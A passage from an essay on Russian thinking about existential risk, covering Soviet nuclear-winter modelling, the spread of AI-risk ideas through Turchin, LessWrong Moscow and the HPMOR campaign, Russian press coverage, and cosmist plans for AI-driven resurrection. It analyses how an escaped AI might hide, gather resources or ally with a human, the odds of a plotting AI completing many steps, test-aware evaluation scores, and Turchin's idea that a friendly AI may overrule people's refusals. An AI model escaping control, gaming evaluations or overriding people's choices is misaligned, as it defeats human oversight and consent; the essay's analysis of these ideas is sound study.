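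Aleksandrov presented the results in Helsinki in September 1983. According to Tarko, an elderly Finnish philosopher told him afterwards that he had gone through the whole war and never been so frightened. A conference in Washington followed on 31 October and 1 November, and scientists in Moscow talked to the Americans by television link. Sagan asked the Soviet side for measurements of dust from its nuclear tests and of smoke from large fires. Moiseev and Aleksandrov later travelled to Washington at the invitation of Senator Edward Kennedy, and Aleksandrov spoke in the Senate.

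### How far the calculation was wrong

Leon Gouré, an analyst working for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, attacked the Soviet research. In *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, Goure (1986) reports that the Soviet scientists never supplied the data Sagan had requested, and that they used the American study's worst-case war of 10,000 megatons instead of its main scenario of 5,000. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov also took an American figure for the light that smoke absorbs and scatters, and mistakenly entered it as absorption alone, even though some scattered light still reaches the ground.

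This made the smoke about three times too absorbent. Stenchikov and an East German colleague corrected the figure in 1985, cutting the smoke's optical depth, a measure of opacity, from 7 to 2.2. If absorption is the only effect and the Sun is overhead, less than 0.1 per cent of the light (*e*⁻⁷) gets through at a depth of 7, compared with about 11 per cent at 2.2. The corrected simulation gave a milder winter, but other Soviet publications went on using the 1983 results.

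Gouré wrote for an agency with an interest in nuclear weapons, and he saw propaganda almost everywhere in the Soviet work. But Tarko's friendly account supports him on one important point. Tarko calls the Soviet and American findings independent, but also says that Aleksandrov belonged to the group that agreed on a common scenario in early 1983. The Soviet climate model was also based on an American one from 1971. Because the two calculations shared their assumptions about smoke, their agreement could not confirm those assumptions. The Moscow simulation was still a useful test, because it produced a severe winter even with winds and an ocean in the model.

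In 1986 the American climate researchers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider also revised the estimates, arguing that the likely cooling was closer to a "nuclear autumn". Later research moved back towards the original conclusion. Robock and colleagues report that in modern models, 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere lowers summer temperatures below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The cold lasts for years because sunlight heats the soot and lifts it above the rain. These scientists are leading defenders of the theory, and researchers still disagree about how much soot burning cities would send that high. The early estimates were presented too confidently, but nuclear winter remains a serious possibility.

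Mikhail Gorbachev said later that the Russian and American models had been "a great stimulus" to act against the arms race. This is good evidence that he valued them, but not proof that they motivated him at the time. Ordinary Soviet citizens heard much less. Tarko remembers only brief newspaper items and a few scientific works, and no popular book. The historian Giulia Rispoli told il manifesto that the early collaboration gave way to mistrust. Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid in 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him.

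### Moiseev's limits on human power

Moiseev kept the cybernetic hope of managing society. Kirtchik notes that he promoted an "economic autopilot", and the book she cites for it came out in 1984, after the nuclear-winter work. But he thought the biosphere called for guidance, which only keeps a system away from disaster, rather than control, which brings it to a chosen state. A thermostat can control a room because the room is simple and a mistake does little harm. People understand the biosphere much less well, and they cannot restart it after a fatal error.

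Moiseev linked this idea to the noosphere of Vladimir Vernadsky, who had expected human thought to reshape the planet. Moiseev saw the noosphere as a stage that humanity might fail to reach. To reach it, people would have to obey what he called an ecological imperative, a set of limits that nobody may cross whatever the immediate benefit. Computer models would help to find these limits. Modellers could simulate the effects of a certain amount of smoke in the atmosphere and see whether people could still grow food. If they could not, governments would have to rule out the actions that produced the smoke, because humanity might not survive a real trial.

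This reasoning resembles the case for acting early on existential risk from AI, since both concern an irreversible disaster that people must judge before it happens. But in a nuclear winter, people lose control of the consequences of their own weapons, and the smoke has no goals and cannot resist them. The argument about AI is that people could lose control to the machine itself.

Moiseev's limits also depend on the quality of the models, and his own centre's calculation exaggerated the smoke's absorption threefold. Such an error matters less for nuclear war, because even a much milder winter would be a reason to avoid war, than for a technology that people want to use, where a misplaced limit either gives up real benefits or permits the disaster. Moiseev hoped that humanity would develop a collective intelligence able to agree on the limits and keep to them. That would require rival governments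 to trust one another's calculations, which the Soviet and American scientists had found difficult even when they started with the same figures.

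## How did the idea of AI existential risk reach Russia, and who holds it there?

The idea reached Russia in the 2000s, when Alexey Turchin, a Moscow transhumanist, translated papers by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky into Russian. He then wrote his own book on human extinction. Yudkowsky is an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of AI. The Russians who have since organised around the idea are mostly students, programmers and independent researchers, and their groups have been small. German Gref, who runs the state-owned Sberbank, has brought parts of the argument to a more powerful audience but does not accept its conclusion.

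### Translators and transhumanists

Danila Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Artyukhov and Igor Kirilyuk organised the Russian Transhumanist Movement around 2003. Kirilyuk translated David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through technology. Around 2013 he helped organise Moscow's first meeting on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good. He introduced visionaries, scientists and officials to one another until his death in 2022.

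Turchin's translations include Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. The Russian version appears on a website about Sergei Kurdyumov, a Soviet mathematician who studied self-organising systems, but the argument came from the West. None of the 104 entries in Bostrom's bibliography is by Norbert Wiener, Stanisław Lem or Nikita Moiseev, whose warnings Russians could already read.

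One of Bostrom's footnotes helps explain why people who wanted to abolish death took an interest in existential risk. Bostrom does not normally count the roughly 150,000 deaths that occur every day as an existential risk, but he makes an exception for anyone who believes that a good future must include many of the people alive now. On that view, the daily deaths are already part of a potential global catastrophe. An immortalist could therefore see ageing and dangerous AI as two parts of one problem.

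### Turchin's catalogue of disasters

Turchin's *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* came out in Russian in 2008, with a preface by Bostrom (2008). Pride, one of the founders of the transhumanist movement, co-edited the series in which the book appeared.

The book largely follows Yudkowsky on AI, including the idea that a machine able to improve itself might quickly surpass its makers. Turchin pays more attention than Yudkowsky to rivalry. He treats superintelligence as a universal weapon, which gives competing projects a reason to finish first, and he considers slower scenarios in which several AIs fight one another. He also discusses AI alongside nuclear war, engineered viruses and nanotechnology, and asks how such disasters might combine.

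Turchin explains his method in *A map typology of human extinction risks*. While writing the book, he showed it to a geologist, a family friend, who told him about a secret design for a nuclear-powered probe that could melt its way towards the Earth's core. Turchin had read an argument that such a probe might release enough gas to kill all life. He was struck by how easily he had found a new danger, and wondered how many more specialists in other fields knew about. He later listed about 100 risks and arranged them in a table by mechanism and historical period, hoping to find new risks from the gaps, as chemists had once predicted unknown elements from gaps in the periodic table.

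A list like this can draw attention to neglected dangers but cannot show how likely they are. Turchin concedes that the probabilities on his map are more or less arbitrary. He chose them to show that the risks are high and growing, and to reach a total of around 50 per cent, in line with earlier estimates by writers such as the astronomer Martin Rees. His total therefore does not independently support those estimates.

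Turchin later moved from listing dangers to setting out the order in which to respond to them. His *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) proposed that people first try to prevent a catastrophe and keep a separate plan for surviving it if prevention fails. By then he was also working for organisations devoted to life extension and digital immortality.

Turchin has since departed further from his Western sources. He argues that an AI that escaped from its owners would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that these tasks conflict. Renting thousands of processors, for example, would help it improve but might expose it. He expects the conflict to slow such an AI down, and thinks an AI that joined forces with a power-hungry billionaire would do better. On this view, a sudden takeover is less likely, but keeping an AI from escaping is not enough, because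 someone might help it willingly.

In 2019 he started an English-language newsletter about catastrophic risks in Russia. Most work on prevention was done in the West, and he thought that even the best Western policies might fail if a disaster began elsewhere. He considered Russia a plausible starting point because it combined advanced technology with poor management, a high tolerance for risk and a wish to catch up with rival armies. Only one of the first issue's seven items dealt with AI. The others included a submarine fire, a nuclear accident and the burning of Siberian forests.

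### A rationality club in a Moscow basement

LessWrong, a discussion website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, brought the idea to Russians who were not necessarily transhumanists. Its members study how to form accurate beliefs and make better decisions, and many of them worry about AI. Volunteers translated several hundred posts into Russian, including much of the "Sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Their site, LessWrong.ru, also has a Russian version of an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside.

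Turchin helped organise the first Moscow meetups in 2011 and 2012. *We Don't Drink Vodka (LW Moscow report)* describes a fresh start in May 2012, when readers began to meet in a Subway restaurant. Attendance rose from five people to 17. Slava Matyukhin, a programmer at the internet company Yandex, joined in 2013 and found the group a room at his office. In 2015, Matyukhin and a co-founder decided to open a permanent space for the group, the co-founder recalled in an interview with HSE University in Moscow.

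They called it Kocherga, the Russian for "fireplace poker", after a quarrel in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein is supposed to have waved one at Karl Popper. It was an "anti-café", where visitors paid about four US cents a minute and got free tea and biscuits. Matyukhin's *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018) reports 40 to 50 events a month and about 1,000 visits. More than 150 people had taken its paid courses in applied rationality. The national chat group had over 1,500 registered members, but only about 150 used it in a given week.

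AI was a small part of Kocherga's activities. Matyukhin's schedule for a typical week lists a seminar on combinatorics, a game about logical fallacies and a class in nonviolent communication, but nothing on AI. Visitors could still encounter the argument for AI risk in Yudkowsky's essays or in conversation, but attendance is a poor measure of how many Muscovites feared AI.

The effective altruists had less success. Matyukhin and others held meetings in 2016 and formed a team of five or six, but it broke up because the members lacked time and a shared aim. Some wanted to work on local causes. Those who gave priority to AI safety generally wanted to study mathematics or computer science and then move abroad, perhaps to work for MIRI. The movement's advice to take a well-paid job and give the money away also had limited appeal in a country with lower incomes. Alexey Ivanov kept some activity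 going in St Petersburg, including meetups on AI safety.

### Sixty-three thousand books

Yudkowsky's most popular work in Russia is a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In his version, a scientist raises Harry, who tests magic by experiment and regards death as an enemy to defeat. Mikhail Samin led a crowdfunding campaign to print the Russian translation, and he describes the campaign as the best-funded in Russian history. It paid for 21,000 three-volume sets.

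About 11,000 sets went to people who had backed the campaign. Kocherga handed out roughly 5,000 copies to 3,000 people in Moscow. According to *Kocherga's leaflet*, most of these readers knew the novel but knew little about LessWrong or effective altruism, so staff put a leaflet about both in each set.

In December 2022, Samin began mailing the remaining sets to winners of Russian and international school olympiads to recruit talented students. *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* describes his plan. A gifted student would read the novel, share it with friends and adopt some of its values. Emails would then introduce the student to effective altruism and to particular problems, including AI. Samin also hoped that graduates of Yandex's data-science school would read about alignment, so that some might one day help prevent Russia from starting an AI arms race.

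He had some reason to think this could work, since he believed most Russian effective altruists had come to the movement through the novel. But that evidence is anecdotal and leaves out everyone who enjoyed the book and did nothing more. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, objecting to an outside grant for giving copies to olympiad contestants, suspected that most recipients never read the novel or read it only for fun. Samin replied, in the discussion *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*, that he had no connection with that grant and that no effective-altruist money had paid for printing his books.

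The plan stalled after the books arrived. By January 2025, according to Samin's *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, about 1,500 winners had received copies, including more than 60 medallists from the international mathematics and informatics olympiads. Another 2,126 copies had gone to libraries, and 6,000 sets were still in storage. Samin had the winners' email addresses, but neither he nor anyone else in the Russian-speaking movement had time to write to them about AI. The only follow-up was an email about a fellowship for school pupils, which a couple of them won. One commenter said that picking out "high-value targets" resembled a cult. Samin answered that capable people should hear about an important problem and then decide for themselves whether to work on it.

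### Sberbank and the "last invention"

Some powerful Russians had heard the argument before Samin's books reached the olympiad winners. TASS's *The risks and rewards when machines outthink humans* summarises a business discussion with Igor Shuvalov, who was First Deputy Prime Minister until 2018. Its list of challenges includes AI escaping human control. Shervin Pishevar, an American investor, raised this and said that some people saw AI as an existential threat. The Russian businessman Ziyavudin Magomedov thought superintelligence was more likely to take 80 to 100 years than 30. Shuvalov worried that technology was not well enough established in Russian life.

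Sberbank went further in 2019, when it said that AI could be humanity's last invention and invited Bostrom to its conference. The phrase comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it stayed under their control. Without Good's condition, the phrase can be a warning or an advertisement. Sberbank had reasons to use it as an advertisement, because it was one of the country's main investors in AI and the government was counting on it to develop the technology. When Vladimir Putin held a meeting on national AI strategy in May 2019, Gref spoke first.

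Gref's recent remarks are also mixed. At a Sberbank technology conference in September 2026, he predicted that developers would declare their next models to be AGI, or AI with general abilities at a human level. But he added that no "monster" would replace the human mind, as V gorode N (2026) reported in *Gref stressed that there will be no "monster"*. He expected the great breakthrough, a close combination of human and artificial intelligence, to come between the 2030s and the 2040s.

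A month later Gref called AI "a baby", however frightening it might seem. According to Vesti's *Gref compared artificial intelligence to a child* (2026), he thought current systems had limited potential because they learn from knowledge people have already accumulated. In the same speech he named the pace of development as one of the biggest challenges. The news agency Prime took this to mean that the pace caused alarm, in *Gref named the pace of AI development one of the biggest "challenges"* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, since a technology at an early stage may soon become hard to manage if it develops very fast. But Gref has not said that anyone should stop building such systems, and his bank would lose money if they did.

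### What the war and the law changed

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke up groups that were already fragile. Kocherga had never made a steady profit. Matyukhin covered most of its losses with money from his Yandex share options, and by 2018 that money was almost gone. Kocherga closed its rooms because of the pandemic and continued online for about two years. After the invasion, Matyukhin left Russia and the project largely ended. He later shut down its last chats and archived the website.

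Other organisers are abroad too. Sasha Berezhnoi, a co-founder of EA Russia, now runs an online group from New York for effective altruists who have no local group. Samin campaigned for democracy in Russia, helped Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and won court cases against the government. He thinks the authorities would probably imprison him if he went back. Navalny's organisation also audited the accounts of Samin's book campaign, and that connection would be risky for anyone still in Russia.

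Samin once gave more than $60,000 to MIRI, but after the invasion he reported that people living in Russia could no longer transfer money abroad. He therefore couldn't offer them copies of the novel in return for donations to foreign charities. Sending a set abroad cost $40 to $100, compared with $5 to $10 within Russia. He hurried because he didn't know whether a new law against mentioning LGBTQ people in books would apply to the novel. The authorities banned some of the public figures and media outlets that had supported the novel, although many of them kept their followers on Telegram.

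So few specialists stayed partly because of the war and partly because the research jobs were in the West. Matyukhin's account shows that people who took AI risk seriously were planning to leave for those jobs as early as 2016.

### Monoid and the teaching of AI safety

Monoid AI Safety Hub has continued to teach in Moscow. Its LessWrong page lists study groups, technical courses, workshops and meetups. In December 2025 it held a secular winter solstice celebration devoted to human values, which the organisers said a good, powerful AI should be aligned with.

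Monoid's seventh course ran from March to June 2026 and covered evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. According to Monoid AI Safety Hub's *Announcement*, the course was free, taught in Russian, and available online or in person, with 100 to 150 participants expected. They would spend five weeks on theory and practical exercises, recording their reasons for each technical choice, and then five weeks on a project with a mentor.

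The course's organisers regarded evaluation as an immature field and wanted students to ask what a test measures and what assumptions it rests on. For example, a model may score well on a test of honesty because it recognises the test. The course is useful even to someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction, because companies and governments also need to know whether a model is reliable.

Most of the course material came from abroad. The exercises used Inspect, free software from the British government's AI Security Institute, and the course design drew on essays by Western researchers. Sanctions and war have not stopped Russians from using open software and published research. However, free materials do not fund salaries, and an introductory course does not lead to any particular job.

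### Western warnings in the Russian press

Ordinary Russian readers could follow the Western argument closely in autumn 2026. Lifehacker's *AI could destroy humanity in the coming decade* (2026) covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and his accusation that AI companies were playing with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. The article, illustrated with a still from *Terminator 2*, explained "p(doom)", the slang for such estimates, and noted that other experts considered the fears exaggerated and a distraction from more urgent problems.

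State media also carried the warnings. In October, InoSMI, which belongs to the state news agency Rossiya Segodnya, published *Calculated: the risk of humanity's death from AI exceeds 50%* (2026), a translation of an article from the German edition of Business Insider. In it, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, says he has stopped saving for retirement and calls on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. The word "calculated" in the headline is misleading, because Soares was giving his own judgement.

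The Russian press kit for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* translates "alignment" as *soglasovanie* ("bringing into agreement"), though its endorsements are still in English. InoSMI instead used a phrase meaning "problems of controlling artificial intelligence", which blurs the difference between alignment and control.

The fear of AI has reached opposition readers as well as pro-government ones. In September Radio Liberty's *AI says "no"* (2026), a column by Svetlana Prokopyeva, discussed the fear of superintelligence after OpenAI released a model with dangerous hacking abilities. The American-funded broadcaster works from abroad, and Russian prosecutors declared it an "undesirable organisation" in 2024.

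Lifehacker and InoSMI quoted no Russian scientist in these articles, so Russians were reading about a dispute among Americans and other Westerners. Press coverage, enrolment at Monoid, and the ratings of a novel in Samin's May 2026 post *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?* are all weak evidence of how many people were persuaded of the risk. None of them can replace a survey that asks a representative sample of Russians, or of Russian AI researchers, how likely they think a catastrophe is.

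### The case for not being afraid yet

Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in designing AI systems at ITMO University in St Petersburg, thinks it is too early to fear superintelligence. In RuNews24's *"They hallucinate and don't set goals"* (2026), he accepts that AI can already solve a wide range of problems, form strategies and surpass people in knowledge. But he says the models invent facts and do not set their own goals, and concludes that humanity is still far from fully handing complex systems over to them.

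An AI that invents facts would struggle to take control from people, because that would require a long series of successful actions while people tried to stop it. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it completes 100 steps in a row only about 37 per cent of the time. A wrong guess about a password or a person's loyalty could expose it. AI's recent successes in mathematics do not fully answer this objection, because a proof checker catches errors before they do harm, and a machine plotting against people would have no such checker.

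The argument is weaker when the system can notice a failure and try again, or when many copies make separate attempts. It also depends on the error rate, which developers are working to reduce. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 90 per cent.

Kugaevskikh's second objection, about goals, counts against stories in which a computer suddenly becomes conscious and turns on its makers. It would be decisive if the danger came only from machines that had goals of their own, but the argument from instrumental convergence applies just as well to goals that people assign.

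His last point is that people can still decide not to put AI in charge of power stations, banks or weapons. An unreliable system gives them a good reason to wait. But they may hand over control piece by piece, as each system becomes reliable enough to save money. Kugaevskikh's "too early" therefore leaves open when people should start to worry, and those who expect fast progress would want an answer before the systems stop making obvious mistakes.

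## What do today's heirs of cosmism say about immortality and AI?

Alexey Turchin, who brought the argument for AI existential risk to Russia, also hopes that a superintelligence will one day raise the dead. He takes the idea of a duty to resurrect them from Nikolai Fedorov, but other Russians who claim Fedorov's legacy draw different conclusions. His religious followers think resurrection is above all a moral effort, and nationalists present cosmism as Russia's answer to Western transhumanism. Outside Russia, writers on AI have borrowed the word "cosmism" but kept little of Fedorov's teaching.

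The anthropologist Anya Bernstein did fieldwork among several of these groups for her book *The Future of Immortality* (2019). The book profiles the owners of a small cryonics company, scientists who study ageing, enthusiasts for brain technology and believers in Fedorov's ideas, and places their disputes in the long history of Russian thought about immortality. Such fieldwork is good evidence of what committed people believe, but not of how many Russians agree with them.

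### Four plans for staying alive

Turchin (2019), in *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality*, compares survival to safety at a nuclear plant, where another barrier takes over if one fails. Plan A is to stay alive until advanced AI exists, mainly by slowing ageing. Plan B is cryonics, or freezing the body or brain in the hope that future technology can revive the person. Plan C is to record enough about a person for a future AI to build a model of them. Plan D is to hope for luck. People have to prepare all the plans at once because a cryonics contract, for example, must be signed before death.

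Turchin thinks that ending ageing would not be enough for immortality. He takes the yearly risk of death for white American girls aged ten, 0.0084 per cent, as about the lowest that humans face. He says this risk gives a life expectancy of 5,925 years, although a constant risk of 0.0084 per cent gives an average of about 11,900. Either way, an accident would eventually kill anyone with only one body, so he wants to move the mind into a computer, which can store backup copies.

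Turchin gives cryonics about a 10 per cent chance of working. In case it fails, *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) advises people to record themselves constantly, write memoirs, take psychological tests and make art. The most useful facts are unique to the person, matter to them and help to predict their behaviour. Facts such as having two legs, which is not unique, or a bank card's PIN, which is unrelated to character, are less useful. Turchin told Vice that data from state mass surveillance might also help.

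Plan D includes "quantum immortality". On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches, and some branch always contains a version of the person who is still alive. Turchin finds little comfort in this, because the survivor might be extremely old, ill and barely conscious. In 2014 IEET, an American institute that studies the ethics of new technology, published an early presentation of the plans that called Plan D "just hope or a bet".

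The first three plans all end with a human mind in a computer that an advanced AI controls, so they depend on that AI being friendly. Turchin still calls pursuing superhuman AI a dangerous way to speed up progress, and would rather spend more on ageing research. He also expects anyone who wants to live forever to help prevent global catastrophes, which would end every plan.

This gives an immortalist reasons both to hurry and to wait. If AI is delayed, more people will die before it arrives, but a badly built AI could kill everyone. People who believe in Plans B and C lose less by waiting, since a frozen brain or a good archive could outlast the delay. But with a 10 per cent chance of success, cryonics gives an elderly person little reason to wait.

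### How a superintelligence would rebuild the dead

Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, proposes that a future AI should resurrect people by simulating history. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The AI collects every trace of the past, including writing, video, brain scans and DNA from graves or even soil.
2. It runs a simulation of human history and steers it towards known results. Homer, for example, must write the *Iliad*.
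3. It skips moments of unbearable pain and works out only their effects on the person.
4. It saves each simulated mind at the moment of death.
5. It moves the saved minds to a simulated afterlife, which at first resembles what each person's religion promised, and gradually teaches them where they really are.

Turchin has a practical reason for simulating everyone together, which is that one piece of evidence can help reconstruct many minds. For example, we can infer from the ruins of a tower that everyone in the town knew the tower. He thinks the task needs enormous computing power more than extreme intelligence, so a moderately superintelligent AI could do it and would be safer than a more intelligent one.

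Turchin's moral reason for resurrecting everyone comes from Fedorov. If people owe resurrection to their parents, the parents will owe it to theirs, and a person who returned alone would be lonely. This holds for each earlier generation, so everyone must be resurrected. Some utilitarians object that creating new, happy people would do more good for less effort. Turchin replies that societies care for the terminally ill, although raising healthy children instead would be cheaper.

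The main difficulty in bringing back the dead is missing information. Nobody can learn from a ruined tower what a particular townsman thought of his wife, and most people left no record at all. Turchin suggests filling the gaps at random. In his example, Bob wants his dead friend John back but remembers only that John's surname was Smith or Simpson. Bob chooses by quantum coin toss and gets a Simpson, although his friend was a Smith. In another universe, a second Bob has lost a Simpson and may get a Smith. If all such universes exist and every Bob takes part, all the dead return in some universe.

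This solution requires those other universes to exist, and Turchin grants that it may not work. It also gives up the son's duty to return life to his own father, which mattered greatly to Fedorov. The son would receive a plausible stranger and have to trust that another son, in a universe he can never reach, had received the right man. Duplicates remain a problem, as they were for Fedorov, because Turchin counts any copy as the same person if no inner experience could reveal the difference.

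A hostile AI could use the same technique to bring people back in order to torture them. Turchin answers that friendly AIs could outnumber the hostile ones. Suppose a hostile AI runs one copy of a suffering woman, and friendly AIs create 999 copies in the same state of mind and then relieve their pain. The woman cannot tell which copy she is, so Turchin thinks she should expect relief. But the copy run by the hostile AI still suffers. Turchin calls the idea controversial.

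Turchin has similar trouble with people who do not want to come back. The AI could replace them in the simulation with characters that have no inner life. If someone were tired of living, it could split the mind in two, keep the part that wanted to live and turn off the other. He also argues that only friendly AIs would respect a refusal, so refusing raises the chance that any copy of the person belongs to a hostile one. He concludes that a friendly AI should probably not take a refusal literally. On this reasoning, a kind AI may overrule people for their own good merely because a cruel one might exist. This leaves hardly more room for refusal than Fedorov's common task, which made no allowance for someone who understood it and declined.

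Turchin does think people must be persuaded that resurrection is good. He expects a friendly AI to act on the combined wishes of humanity, so even a friendly AI may neglect the dead if few of the living want them back.

### The digital Igor Kirilyuk

A crude version of Plan C already exists. In January 2026, a friend of Igor Kirilyuk, the Moscow transhumanist who died in 2022, dreamed that a digital Kirilyuk had phoned him. The LessWrong post *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes how the dream prompted an acquaintance to build a digital version of him. The builder combined 2,000 pages of private messages, 1,300 pages of scientific publications and material from Kirilyuk's mother, then instructed Anthropic's Claude Code and other programs to play Kirilyuk.

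The result is an agent that restarts itself every half hour to think about what to do next. It lives in an imaginary garden with a ginger cat, which the mother requested. Running it costs a little over $100 a month, and somebody has to correct its errors every day. It forgets things and keeps returning to Kirilyuk's unfinished dissertation. A close friend found its style and slang highly accurate, but other people reacted badly, mostly because of their views on consciousness or their Christian beliefs.

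In *Sideloading* (2024), Turchin describes a more reliable method for people who are still alive. They write down the facts that best predict their behaviour, talk to the model and correct its mistakes. Kirilyuk could not do this. His friends can judge whether the model sounds like him, but nobody can check whether it reproduces the thoughts he kept to himself.

Valeria Pride, who runs the Russian cryonics company KrioRus, makes much stronger claims about the model than its builder does. In ForkLog's *Inside Russia's cryonics industry*, an interview from March 2026, she calls it "a full-fledged personality" with emotions and says she could not bring herself to turn it off. She quotes Fedorov's goal of resurrecting everyone and regards AI copies as a first stage. Her evidence for the model's personality is that she recognised Kirilyuk's intonation and sentences, but this shows only that the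 model imitates Kirilyuk well.

A commenter on the LessWrong post compares such a model to Balzac, who could write about a weeping character while drinking coffee and thinking about his next sentence. A program trained to produce the words of grief may likewise learn an easy way to produce them without feeling any. The builder agrees that the model's reports of emotion are not evidence that it feels anything, and thinks the living person supplies the feeling through empathy. Although this does not bring Kirilyuk back, it may comfort his mother, who talks to the model as her son.

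Consent is uncertain here too. Kirilyuk's mother gave permission, and Kirilyuk himself would probably have approved, since he had devoted his life to the movement. A critic of *Sideloading* argues that permission from the copy would be meaningless, because its maker can easily get it to agree.

### What KrioRus promised

KrioRus also stores Kirilyuk's brain. Pride and seven other enthusiasts founded the company in 2006, after deciding that American cryonics was too expensive and complicated. She told ForkLog that staff begin only after a doctor pronounces death. They cool the body, replace the blood with chemicals that harden into a gel instead of ice, and lower the temperature to −196°C over about ten days. Up to ten bodies hang head down in one large vacuum flask, so that the brains stay cold longest if the liquid nitrogen runs low.

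KrioRus charges about 3.8 million roubles to store a whole body and 1.8 million to store a brain, plus transport. The contract also covers revival, but the fee would not pay for it. The company hopes to cover that with money and property its clients leave in their wills.

KrioRus has frozen a large number of people for such a small field. It froze nine in 2015 and only two in 2016, according to Vechnaya Molodost (2017), a Russian website about life extension. Vesti's *Russia is second in the world by number of cryopreserved bodies* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Russia had 109 of the world's 740 frozen people, second to the United States with 566. The figures come from KrioRus's own science director, Igor Artyukhov.

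Nobody has revived any of them. Pride points out that scientists have successfully frozen and thawed a rat's kidney, which is real progress. But a kidney only has to filter blood again, while a brain would have to keep a particular person's memories and character, which Artyukhov himself calls the hardest problem. Evgeny Alexandrov, the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences' commission on pseudoscience, said that cryonics had no scientific basis and called it "an exclusively commercial undertaking", according to The Moscow Times' *Brain Freeze* (2020).

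A frozen person also depends on the company surviving for decades. KrioRus nearly didn't survive when Pride fell out with her former husband, Danila Medvedev, another founder of the Russian Transhumanist Movement. *Valeria took neuropatients (including my mother's brain)*, a LessWrong post by a client's child, describes the dispute. Pride had moved the stored brains to a new site, while the whole bodies stayed in a building that Medvedev controlled. In September 2021 people working for her loaded the flasks holding the bodies onto a truck. The police stopped it nearby and the flasks went back, but they were leaking.

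Each side claimed to be in the right. Pride says she has since become the company's sole owner, which ends the quarrel between owners but makes the company depend heavily on one person. She plans to turn it into a trust eventually. The post's author now places more hope in digital immortality than in cryonics.

Medvedev told Vechnaya Molodost that Russians readily understand the idea of reviving the dead. Very few Russians have acted on it. KrioRus differs fundamentally from Fedorov's plan because it preserves only people who pay or whose families pay.

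### The 2045 Initiative

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 with a four-stage plan. By 2020, people would control a robot body through a link to the brain. By 2025, surgeons would move a dying person's brain into an artificial body. By 2035, engineers would transfer a personality to an artificial brain, and by 2045, people would live in bodies resembling holograms.

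Researchers elsewhere have enabled paralysed people to move robotic arms through brain implants, so the first stage had some basis in existing technology. The deadline for the second stage has passed without a brain transplant. Turchin had already noted in *Digital Immortality* that the initiative seemed to have become less active by early 2018. Itskov's schedule required several separate breakthroughs in order, and neither publicity nor money could guarantee any of them.

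### Semenova and the work of love

Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014), the literary scholar who did the most to revive Fedorov's reputation, also expected technology to help raise the dead. She discovered Fedorov in 1972 while studying French existentialism. She admired Albert Camus for facing the absurdity of a life that ends in death, but thought he offered only ways of living with it, while Fedorov proposed to end death itself. She edited the first mass edition of Fedorov's works in 1982 and ran a seminar on him from 1987 until her death. She and her daughter, Anastasia Gacheva, later published his collected works in five volumes.

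According to Filosofia's *Semenova, Svetlana*, Semenova saw photography, video and computing as possible forerunners of resurrection because they store and reproduce more and more of what would otherwise vanish. She also suggested that memory might hold enough information to restore a person without a search for the original particles, which puts her closer to Turchin than to Fedorov on this point.

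Semenova disagreed with the technologists about what resurrection is. She saw it chiefly as a moral effort, "a deeply intimate, sublimely and intensively loving process" in which children give birth to their parents. An AI that rebuilt the dead automatically could satisfy Turchin, but by Semenova's standard it would leave the children no part in it. In an anthology of cosmist writing, she and Gacheva held that humanity should direct evolution by "reason and moral sense", so neither reason alone nor a powerful tool would be enough.

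Filosofia points out a weakness in her position. She argued that the common task would make sense even if God did not exist, since people could then create the divine life that religion had only imagined. This opens the task to unbelievers but partly detaches it from the spiritual change that Christianity requires before the resurrection of the body. Filosofia also warns that in a world which always obeyed human desire, one person could impose their desires on everyone else.

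Some Russian academics contrast cosmism more sharply with transhumanism. Ilya Alexandrov, in *Russian cosmism and transhumanism*, argues that cosmists made new human powers depend on moral perfection, whereas transhumanists would gradually replace the body with machinery. In *Russian cosmism and posthumanism*, he extends this objection to the replacement of all living things with artificial ones. Tumarkina (2023), in *The Evolution of Death and Immortality Ideas*, proposes adding cosmist ideas to a purely technological view of the future as a kind of inoculation.

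This contrast fits Fedorov and Semenova much better than Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who imagined advanced beings painlessly wiping out life they judged imperfect. Semenova herself wanted to change the body, and expected resurrected people to feed on sunlight and air and to grow new organs at will. Transhumanists could accept all of that, so the disagreement is over whether moral improvement has to come with it.

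### The Izborsky Club's answer to the West

Cosmism attracted Russian officials after 1991 because the Soviet Union's collapse left the country without an official ideology. In 1994 Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of the Security Council, proposed making it the basis of Russia's national identity. *State Ideology, Science, and Pseudoscience in Russia* (Terbish, 2022) describes how Kirsan Ilyumzhinov, president of Kalmykia, a Buddhist republic near the Caspian Sea, tried and failed to establish a new state ideology that drew on cosmism.

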